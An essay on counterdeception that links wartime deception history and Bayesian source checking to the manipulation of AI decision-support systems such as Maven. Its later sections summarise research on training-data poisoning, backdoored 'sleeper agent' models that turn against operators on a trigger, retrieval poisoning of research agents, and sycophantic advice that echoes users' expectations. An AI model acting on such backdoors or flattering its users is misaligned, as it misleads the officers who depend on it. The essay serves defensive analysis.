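# Counterdeception and the detection of manipulated AI decision support

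## Deception, counterdeception and AI advisers

Counterdeception is the work of detecting an adversary's deception and limiting its effect. Military staffs and intelligence services developed it because they could never be sure whether they had obtained an agent's report, an aerial photograph or an intercepted message by luck or because the enemy wanted them to have it. Armed forces and governments now get much of their analysis from AI software. An adversary who can slant that software's output can mislead the people who rely on it, so they need a way to notice when it has been manipulated.

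### Denial and deception

Intelligence officers usually speak of deception together with denial. Bruce (2020), who served in the first CIA unit to study foreign deception as a regular assignment, defines both in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*. Denial is whatever an adversary does to keep true information from the target by blocking or degrading intelligence collection. Deception is the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion by putting "false, misleading, or even true but tailored information" into intelligence channels to influence what analysts conclude or what their readers perceive.

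An adversary often uses both denial and deception at one site. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built command posts deep underground near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, where its leaders could shelter during a war. Burying the posts was a form of denial, while the builders practiced deception by making the sites look like research facilities in American satellite images.

The words "true but tailored" widen the definition a good deal. If somebody picks ten accurate reports from a hundred because they all point one way, an official who reads only those ten ends up with a false picture, and checking each report for accuracy would not help.

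*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA by a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, adds purpose to the definition. Deception in the full sense is deliberately causing a target to believe something false so that it acts to the deceiver's advantage, so a lie that nobody believes does not qualify. The defender can try to avoid forming the false belief, but can also limit the damage after it has begun to form. For example, a commander who half believes a false report can still keep a reserve back.

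Deceivers can try to confuse a target or to make it certain of something false. Daniel and colleagues call the first kind "ambiguity-increasing" deception. The deceiver multiplies plausible threats until the target waits for more information or spreads its forces thinly. Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944, worked largely this way. The Allies staged threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and the Germans held forces in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France.

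"Misleading" deception removes doubt instead, by making one wrong answer attractive. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. It also exploited Stalin's expectation that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack. The historian Barton Whaley, whom the study quotes, judged that the deception left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

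Few cases are so pure, because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility. Fortitude South was the Allied effort to persuade the Germans that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, and powerful German forces stayed there for six weeks after D-Day. But in the days before the landing, German commanders were still covering the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place the case about three-quarters of the way from confusion to complete misdirection. They also observe that plans meant to mislead tend to end up only confusing the target when it delays its choice.

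The difference matters for detection because a confused staff knows it is confused and keeps looking, while a staff that has accepted one false story sees its evidence fit that story and has little reason to look further.

### From source to decision

A channel is any route by which information reaches a decision maker, such as a newspaper, a satellite, a listening station, a diplomat, a spy or, now, an AI system. The most famous channel for deception is the double agent, a spy whom one intelligence service believes is its own but another controls. A double agent is valuable to the deceiver because the target already trusts him and sends him questions that reveal what it wants to know. Double agents under British control supplied most of the agent reports that supported Fortitude South.

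In Daniel and colleagues' account, channel monitors then pick up signals, which are single pieces of evidence, and analysts combine them into indicators of what the enemy intends. Gatekeepers in the agencies and on command staffs decide which results go forward, and civil or military leaders act on those. Suppose a newspaper places a general far from the coast, radio traffic falls off, and a photograph shows ships unloading cargo. Each signal means little alone, but together they suggest that no landing is coming soon, and a deceiver can arrange all three.

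False information can enter at any of these stages. The enemy can stage the scene that a satellite photographs, plant false claims in an agent's report, or tamper with a message on its way. He can choose evidence that fits what analysts already expect. If he has someone among the gatekeepers, he can do a lot just by withholding true reports.

A deception can also fail if a signal arrives garbled, or if the target misreads, dismisses or misses it. Deceivers therefore look for feedback on how the target is reacting, but a target that realises this can send back false reactions and deceive them in turn. Despite these risks, Daniel and colleagues concluded that deception nearly always brings some advantage to those who try it.

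### AI decision support

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as the "senses and sense-making" that decision makers delegate. AI decision support systems take over part of both. These systems are software that uses AI to analyse information, rank options or recommend action to a human who decides.

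*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a targeting case in which people make every formal decision but an AI system determines most of what they see. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, then returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When news comes that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the new option involves a munition with a larger blast. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that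 the target escapes.

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. In September 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official's statement that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000. The growth came with Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day), though the figure does not show how many of those targets the software proposed. Stanley's office also says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven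 to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Other military uses of AI are further removed from targeting. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes work at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world. During the Iran war, technical experts sat with the command's operators and prototyped dozens of applications, including AI bots. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon has also begun a pilot programme in which AI helps to manage the classification and handling of sensitive military information. Such software does no targeting, but it could influence who gets to read what, as gatekeepers do.

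### The gap in US policy

The main American policy on machines and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Developers must test these weapons against adversaries who adapt, protect them from tampering, and use data sources that personnel can audit. Anyone worried about a manipulated adviser would want the same precautions, but the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

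Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support falls outside the Pentagon's directive. They attribute this neglect to a presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. They think this is wrong because people under time pressure struggle to verify recommendations independently, and because the system has narrowed the choice before they see it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and require human review of every such target.

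The directive's text seems to support the argument, with some qualification. The directive covers semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it plausibly applies to target-ranking software built into a weapon. It is much harder to apply the directive to a system such as Maven, which serves a headquarters. The department's 2020 AI principles do cover decision support, and they call for auditable methods and data sources across the department's AI, but they are general and do not require the senior reviews that the directive does.

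Congress may narrow the gap. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that would require records of target selection data and logic and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The framework was part of the committee's draft of the annual defence bill and had not become law. The boundary is also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

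### Sensor, agent or analyst

A manipulated AI adviser is a decision support system whose advice an adversary has altered through the system's training, weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), instructions or inputs. Intelligence services have never had to check anything quite like this, but they have long checked sensors, agents and analysts, and an AI adviser can resemble any of them.

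A model that marks vehicles in satellite images is much like a sensor. A sensor has no loyalties, so the enemy misleads it by changing what is in front of it, with paint, netting or decoys. Its users protect themselves by learning what it cannot detect, testing it on known objects, and comparing its readings with those of an instrument that works on a different principle.

When the adviser reports on things its users cannot see, by a process they cannot follow, it is closer to a human agent. The worry then is that somebody else controls it. To detect this in an agent, case officers ask how he could know what he reports, test him with questions they can already answer, and watch for changes in his habits. A tampered model could perform well for months, as a patient double agent does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in testing and work against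 their operators only when a particular trigger is present.

An honest and able analyst can still reach the conclusion that the enemy prepared for him. Supervisors therefore examine his reasoning by asking which reports he relied on, what other explanations he considered, and whether a colleague with the same file would agree. A sound AI model working from planted documents can be misled in much the same way.

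The system in the targeting case performs all three roles within a few minutes. It recognises vehicles, summarises intercepts that perhaps nobody on the staff has read, and ranks the results. A staff that tests only how well the system recognises vehicles could miss a fault in how it ranks the results.

AI advisers also differ from human agents in ways that could help either side. Investigators can copy a model, restore the same starting state each time, change a single document and see whether the recommendation changes, whereas a human agent who is asked the same question twenty times remembers being asked before. Engineers can also examine the model's internal workings, though how much they can learn that way is uncertain, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. An attacker with a copy of the model can test a deception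 in private, whereas the deceivers of 1944 had to wait and see how the Germans reacted. Paid access to a similar commercial model might be nearly as useful to an attacker, and Maven reportedly uses a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude.

The other difference is scale. One model may serve thousands of users, and if someone tampers with it, officers in many headquarters may receive the same slanted advice. When they compare notes, they will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation. Their agreement would be weak evidence, because they have not consulted independent channels, meaning channels with separate errors and separate exposure to the deceiver. Replacing six or more older systems with one presumably makes such channels scarcer. However, a model with many users also produces many records, and one proven case of tampering can put all its users on guard.

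### How far a clue should move an opinion

Checks on a source produce clues more often than proof. An analyst can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clue should change an opinion. Suppose a service has 100 agents and has reason to think the enemy controls 20 of them. Before any further evidence, the probability that a given agent is controlled, called the prior, is 20 per cent. One agent then sends a true warning of an attack, just too late for anyone to use it. If 60 per cent of controlled agents would send such a warning, because it builds trust without harming the enemy, and 15 per cent of honest agents would do so through bad luck, then the warning is four times as probable if the agent is controlled as if he is honest. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio.

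Counting heads gives the answer. Of the 20 controlled agents, 12 send a late warning, and so do 12 of the 80 honest ones. Half of the 24 agents who send late warnings are therefore under control, and the probability for this agent has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, which is the posterior. Stated in odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds that an agent is controlled are 1 to 4, and multiplying by four makes them even. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the prior. A fairly strong clue has raised the probability that the agent is controlled to only 50 percent, and the probability would be lower still if controlled agents were rarer. A capable deceiver tries to lower the likelihood ratio. If he has his agents send late warnings only as often as honest agents do, the ratio falls to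 one and the clue no longer helps the service tell them apart.

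## How often targets have caught deception

Historians have recorded many military deceptions that worked but relatively few that the target caught in time. The best-known count is in *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969). Whaley searched the histories of 16 wars fought between 1914 and 1968 for every war, campaign or major battle that opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, and found 68 cases.

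Whaley treated deception as an act by the attacker, whether or not it works, and surprise as the victim's failure to predict the attack, so either can occur without the other. Attackers used deception and achieved surprise in 50 of his cases, achieved surprise without deception in 11, and used deception without achieving surprise in 7. Those who used deception therefore achieved surprise in 50 of 57 cases, or 88 per cent.

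*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), which tries to apply experimental psychology to intelligence work, reports from Whaley's study that deception succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. The difference from the 88 per cent figure is about two cases. Heuer also reports that 79 per cent of the cases exploited something the target already believed.

Whaley found that no attacker on the list kept his plans wholly secret. There were more or less specific warnings every time, including before Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union. These warnings don't by themselves show that the victims ignored plain evidence, because a historian who knows where the attack took place can easily pick out the reports that pointed there. To judge how good the warnings were, he would also need the equally specific reports of attacks that never happened, and a list that starts from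 real operations mostly leaves those out.

Experience at deceiving others did not help much either. Whaley found that the deceiver nearly always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception, though he admits that this offends common sense. The British were the most accomplished deceivers of the Second World War, yet they believed a flimsy German campaign suggesting that the invasion of Britain was still on for over a year after Hitler had cancelled it.

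After excluding the most extreme tenth of his cases, Whaley found that attackers who achieved surprise inflicted about five casualties for each one they suffered, compared with about one for each without surprise. The editor who published an article by the intelligence officers Davis and Grabo remarked that an enemy could do the same calculation and find the same attractive odds.

A CIA report, *Deception Maxims* (1981), worked from a larger set of 232 engagements, with tactical actions alongside strategic ones.

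| Type of engagement | Engagements | Ended in surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception that fitted the target's beliefs | 110 | 106 (96%) |
| Deception that did not fit them | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| No deception | 101 | about a third |

Altogether surprise followed in 123 of the 131 engagements with deception, or 94 per cent.

### Playing to what the target believes

*FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a US Army field manual on battlefield deception, uses these counts to support Magruder's principle, named after the Confederate general John Magruder, that it is generally easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to give him a new one. In the larger set, 84 per cent of the deceptions played to the target's expectations, which suggests that planners worked this way long before anyone counted the cases.

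Terrain, weather and supply often make one place the natural point of attack, and the defender can see this as well as the attacker can. Heuer writes that the attacker can either strike there and try to persuade the defender to look elsewhere, or strike elsewhere and reinforce what the defender already expects. Heuer thinks the second course seldom fails, because of how people handle unclear evidence.

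Expectations influence perception most when the evidence is ambiguous, and intelligence analysts work with ambiguous evidence nearly all the time. They also start on a problem early, when the evidence is least clear. Heuer cites an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people who had first seen a blurred image had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. An analyst who has followed a crisis from the first day may therefore understand it less well than a minister who first sees the file in the third week.

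New evidence arrives in pieces, each too small to change an analyst's mind. American analysts said that before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 they had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's and had not reviewed the accumulated evidence as a whole. Once analysts have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in its being right.

People can keep a belief even after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, then explained that this feedback had been random. The participants still kept their false impressions of their own ability. Heuer infers that beliefs planted by a double agent may survive his exposure. During the war, British officers tried to discredit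 one double agent so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides.

Heuer acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. He repeated several of them informally with working analysts and got the same results, but he concedes that it is difficult to trace any particular historical misjudgement to one of these tendencies.

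Normandy is the usual example. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers thought that the Allies would land at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies knew this from Ultra, their reading of encrypted German signals, so they only had to supply evidence for a threat that the Germans already expected. That left a good deal of room for error, because a target who misses half the false signals will still believe what he believed before. By 13 June, a week after the landing, German commanders understood how large the force in Normandy was, but Hitler apparently still took the landing for a diversion and expected an attack at the Pas de Calais.

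The same feature makes it hard to credit such successes to the deceiver, because a target that is told what it already thinks behaves much as it would have anyway. When Plan Bodyguard feigned a threat to Norway, Allied planners saw from Ultra that German troops were staying there and concluded that the ruse had worked. The US Army judges that they were wrong. Hitler kept the troops in place because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny", and he would presumably have done so without the ruse.

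A deceiver can also create an expectation and exploit it later. In the weeks before three large German warships broke out of Brest in February 1942, German signals units jammed British coastal radar at the same time every day. British operators came to attribute the interference to atmospheric conditions. They made the same mistake on the day of the breakout, and the ships escaped.

### What the success rate measures

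Whaley's way of searching probably raised the rate. Only six of his cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. In the introduction to the 2007 reprint, he gives a rule of thumb he worked out halfway through the research: "Whenever some source reports surprise, look closely for deception". This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it doesn't prompt a search where there was no surprise, as when a defender took no notice of an attacker's false trail.

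The comparison with undeceived targets is even less reliable. Whaley's 1969 material contains 30 surprises without deception and 53 operations that he knew had involved neither surprise nor deception. By those numbers, undeceived targets were surprised in 36 per cent of cases, close to the third in the CIA report. But Whaley chose the 53 as examples from a much larger number of ordinary offensives. If he had included 200 of them, the share would have dropped to 13 per cent and deception would have looked even more powerful. He says that his 47 tactical cases are neither a statistical sample nor a complete inventory, and the larger set mixes tactical cases with strategic ones.

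The support for Magruder's principle is also thinner than 110 cases suggest. Deceptions that fitted the target's beliefs achieved surprise 96 per cent of the time, and the others 81 per cent. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time in a random sample, but these cases were not randomly sampled, and the contrast depends on eight failures, four in each group. If a second historian reclassified two of the four failures in the second group, the lower rate would rise to 90 per cent. Hindsight could easily affect such judgements, because a historian who knows that the target was fooled will look for the belief that made it possible. Good intelligence may also explain part of the gap, since planners who know what the enemy expects usually have it, and it would improve any deception. Even the deceptions that did not fit the target's beliefs achieved surprise in 17 of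 21 attempts, so a target has little reason to expect an open mind to protect it.

All these figures measure surprise, which is only loosely related to detection. A staff can recognize a false story and still misjudge the hour of the attack, or believe the story and happen to have reserves in the right place. Surprise is also a matter of degree. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison classed Normandy as a merely tactical surprise, because the Germans expected an invasion and were missing only the date, exact beaches and strength. Whaley thought this was quibbling and counted Normandy as a strategic surprise.

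Whether a deception counts as a success can also depend on which target is considered. Whaley counts the British as dupes of the German invasion hoax. The US Army lists one part of it, a 1941 operation called Shark, among failed deceptions because the Germans had just 5 landing barges and 10 fishing smacks to carry the force they claimed to be sending. Yet Shark was meant to cover the movement of troops to the east, and Stalin did not foresee the attack that followed.

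Missing cases could raise or lower the success rate. Suppose that 20 more strategic deceptions failed and left no trace in the histories Whaley used. His 50 successes in 57 attempts would become 50 in 77, or 65 per cent. If instead 20 more deceptions worked so well that nobody discovered them, the rate would be 91 per cent. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, but Whaley has no separate entry for Operation Cockade, an Allied attempt of 1943 that the US Army calls probably the largest deception failure on record. He finished his book shortly before the British and American governments began to open their wartime deception files.

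A success rate of around 90 per cent means that the serious deceptions historians recorded usually achieved some surprise, so a defender would be unwise to count on catching the next one. The rate does not measure an analyst's chance of finding deception when looking for it, because the counts do not separate targets that looked from targets that did not. It also does not help an analyst decide whether a particular report is false, because even if nine in ten deceptions succeed, only one report in a thousand might be part of one.

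### Deceptions that the target saw through

The US Army describes seven failed deception operations, all from the Second World War, and in most of them the enemy does not seem to have detected the deception. Some went unnoticed, and others lacked the ships or aircraft to be believable. In early 1942 German radio operators sent false traffic to suggest that a strong force held a weak sector east of Vyazma, near Moscow, and the Russians promptly attacked it with superior numbers. They may have recognised the traffic as false, or they may have believed it and decided they could win anyway.

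German analysts detected most Soviet radio deception on the Eastern Front, where the Soviets tried to mislead them with false radio traffic about once every two weeks. The analysts compared what they heard with air reconnaissance and agents' reports, which exposed the deception because the Soviets had staged only the radio traffic. The US Army adds that the ruses were careless and that their frequency probably also gave them away.

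The German analysts' success had limits. We know hardly anything about the ruses they may have missed, and Whaley observes that the Russians still managed to deceive the Germans. Catching a poor imitation every fortnight could even make a staff too confident that it would recognise a good one.

Cockade failed for a different reason. In 1943 the Allies tried to keep German troops in the west, away from the Russian front, by simulating preparations to invade France. The plan included a feigned assault on Brittany, decoy aircraft and gliders, and 14 small raids of the kind that might precede a landing. Only eight raids took place. One party turned back when it met a German trawler, abandoned a second attempt because of the weather, and failed to climb the cliffs on its third. The Germans apparently did not notice the raids. The soldiers training for one of the feigned assaults did not believe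 the cover story, and their loose talk may have reached German intelligence.

The US Army cites, without endorsing, two writers who claim that the Germans heard Roosevelt and Churchill reveal on the transatlantic telephone on 29 July 1943 that Cockade was a trick. German engineers had broken the telephone's scrambler by the autumn of 1941. The US Army gives more weight to the implausibility of the threat. The Germans had too many sources on Allied strength for the Allies to control them all, and those sources showed that an invasion in 1943 was unrealistic. German staffs could dismiss the threat by asking whether the Allies had the means to carry it out.

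This is detection of a sort, but it also looks like Magruder's principle in reverse. Heuer points out that the habits of mind that help a deceiver reinforce a target's belief also protect the target when the deceiver has to change one. The Germans did not expect an invasion in 1943, the Allies failed to persuade them otherwise, and the Germans happened to be right. A year later the Allies did have the means to invade, so asking whether they had the means no longer exposed the false threat, and the Germans were wrong about where they would land. The Soviet radio ruses are better evidence that targets can detect deception through effort, because the analysts compared one channel with another.

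Analysts who find a fake may still not learn all they can from it. Whaley noticed that intelligence staffs who identified dummy tanks or guns used the discovery only to correct their count of the real ones. He found no instance in which they plotted the fakes on a separate map to see what the enemy wanted them to think. A cluster of dummy guns opposite one sector may reveal a good deal about where the enemy wants the defender to look, even though it reveals little about his strength.

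### Advice that agrees with the user

Applying Magruder's principle to people who rely on AI is an inference, because Whaley's cases contain no machine advisers and Heuer's experiments predate them. The inference has some support, since the weakness Heuer describes lies in the person who reads the report, whoever or whatever produced it. An officer who expects an attack in the north has little reason to open the underlying reports if his system ranks the north first, but he will probably want to know why if it ranks the south first. An adversary who could tamper with the system would therefore face the least scrutiny by strengthening the conclusions its users already favour.

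Checking advice less closely when it matches expectations can be reasonable. Suppose an officer must choose between two sectors, and he and his AI system are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. He should therefore spend his limited time on the disagreements. But if somebody has altered the system to repeat whatever he expects, its agreement adds no information and he is still right only 80 per cent of the time. He cannot tell from the advice alone whether this has happened. A system that no enemy had altered would do the same damage if its training had made it too inclined to agree with its user, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy.

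To measure how much less people check advice they already agree with, researchers could plant the same error in advice that matches users' views and in advice that contradicts them, then count how often users open the evidence and how often they find the error. Showing that people like agreeable advice or say they trust it more would not be enough, because someone can trust an adviser and still check the evidence.

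Two features of AI advice might make deception even harder to catch. First, users often type their expectations into an AI system as part of the question, where anyone with access to the queries can read them, whereas the Allies needed Ultra to learn what Hitler expected. Second, as one system replaces several, its users see fewer conflicting reports. Heuer cites research in which people were more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger but partly contradictory body, which is why deceivers try to control as many channels as they can.

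A headquarters can switch off its AI adviser within minutes of finding that it has been compromised, but the suicide-note experiment suggests that officers may keep the picture of the enemy they formed while using the adviser. They would need to search the records for judgements that relied on its advice and work them out again from other evidence.

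## How AI advice can be manipulated

When officers suspect that their AI adviser has misled them, the evidence investigators can find depends on how the adversary manipulated it. The adversary may have planted text in the model's training data, tampered with the model itself, planted documents that the model looks up, hidden instructions in material that it reads, or recruited someone at the developer to bias it.

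Many current AI advisers rely on language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text using an enormous collection, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. Once in service, it may also look up documents before it answers.

### Poisoned training data

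Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An attacker can poison pretraining data without any access to the developer, by putting text on web pages that the developer's software will later copy. This may affect everyone who uses any model trained on those pages, though the attacker has little control over which models those are.

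Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase, called the trigger, appeared. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor.

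The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

One person could write 250 documents, so large models are less safe from poisoning than their size suggested. But this result falls far short of showing that an AI military adviser could be corrupted the same way. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The number 250 may also not apply in every case, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*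 (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights on a poisoned collection of text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. The largest model did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests, and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. However, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about half a million documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different, weaker trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run.

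An adversary who wants to mislead a staff would usually prefer slanted AI advice to gibberish or a rogue command. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of slant in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They wrote short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, added them to the training data, and counted how often the model preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, that rate rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on clean examples it was 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a model that was never trained on the poisoned data.

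So fine-tuning mostly removed the kind of poisoning a deceiver would probably find most useful. It removed more of the slant from large models than from small ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked better in larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why model size had opposite effects. All of these models are far smaller than the ones governments are likely to use.

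An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in a sample of about 182,000 web pages, found them on 3.4 per cent, and simulated what would happen to a planted comment when a developer extracted and filtered the text. They estimated a 0.13 per cent chance that an attacker could add a comment to a randomly chosen page and that the comment would reach the training data. In a large web crawl, 0.13 per cent of the pages is more than Wikipedia contributes to a typical training set.

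In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that models in everyday use give answers more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, they studied China in more detail by documenting state-coordinated text in open training collections, running pretraining experiments, and then auditing commercial models. They conclude that state control of the media already influences what commercial models produce. This need not involve any plan to deceive foreigners, since a government that scripts newspapers for its own citizens will influence any model trained on those newspapers.

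Poisoning leaves a trace in the training data but very little in the model. A developer who has kept the training data can search it, and Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates to see what somebody added. A headquarters that buys access to a commercial model usually can't make these checks because it doesn't have the training data.

The closest historical counterpart to a model trained on poisoned data is a spoofed sensor, such as the British coastal radar that the Germans jammed for weeks before the breakout from Brest. The British could later list the days on which the interference had occurred, but a model contains no comparable record of how each training document affected it. The Germans also chose whom to mislead, whereas someone who poisons the open web may corrupt his own side's models too.

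### Tampered models and fine-tuning data

An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data or a model's weights can choose targets much more precisely, because the change affects only the people who use that version, which could be a single ministry. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Many organisations also start from a model published by someone else, and an attacker could have altered its weights.

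The number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta chatbot and an OpenAI chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor in the Meta model.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which small models learned to answer Michael, and nobody else, in German. One model failed to learn this from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, and adding clean examples could make the poison more effective. Clean data did weaken the poison when there were few poisoned examples. One model trained with 100,000 clean examples learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned ones but not from 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, the behaviour appeared in every run, even with 400,000 clean ones. A buyer who is unsure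 about a contractor's data therefore cannot make it safe just by adding a lot of clean data.

Comparing a model file's digital fingerprint with the published one will show whether an attacker replaced the file after publication, but not whether he tampered with the model before then. The only evidence of earlier tampering may be the training records and whatever engineers can find by scanning the model.

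A backdoored model is the closest equivalent to a patient double agent. But a double agent needs a controller, and counterintelligence officers have often looked for meetings and messages between the two. A backdoor needs no contact once installed, so there may be nothing to intercept. It is also less flexible, because the attacker has to decide in advance what will trigger it and what it will do, while a double agent can ask for new instructions when the situation changes.

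### Poisoned retrieval sources

Retrieval poisoning means planting false documents where an AI system will look them up while answering. The attacker needs write access to a page, wiki or shared folder that the system consults, but not to the model itself. The advice changes as soon as the system finds the planted text, and anyone whose question leads the system to that text may be affected, whichever model they use.

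*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17 to 23 per cent of the pages that three such agents retrieved came from sites where the public can write. The same few pages appeared repeatedly for different questions, so running many searches does not necessarily dilute the effect of a single bad page.

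The researchers then altered search results without changing the real web. They added as few as 13 words to one page to recommend something that did not exist. The search returned the altered text in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and the agent's report named the invented item in 38 to 51 per cent of those runs. Roughly a fifth to two-fifths of all reports would therefore have carried the false recommendation. One report described a fictitious restaurant near Austin as "highly recommended". In a test with 460 questions about medical supplements, the agents recommended a fake compound 10 per cent of the time.

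This manipulation has spread beyond the laboratory, at least in commerce. After publicity about an early version of the work, members of an online supplements forum recognised that somebody was targeting them and changed how they moderate posts.

This route leaves the best evidence. The planted page exists, it often has an edit history, and the report may cite it, as the restaurant report did. The page is harder to find when no one already suspects it. Zhang and colleagues tried simple filters on what the agents read and wrote, but these did not reliably catch the planted content. Excluding all publicly editable pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

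An adversary can manipulate AI advice by planting a document, just as he might to deceive an intelligence officer. An officer who obtains the document can ask how it reached him and whether it was too easy to get. But the reader of an AI report sees one sentence from it among sentences from reputable sources, and doesn't see the circumstances that might have raised suspicion.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

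The best-known suspected large-scale attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a warning by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The non-profit called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

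NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

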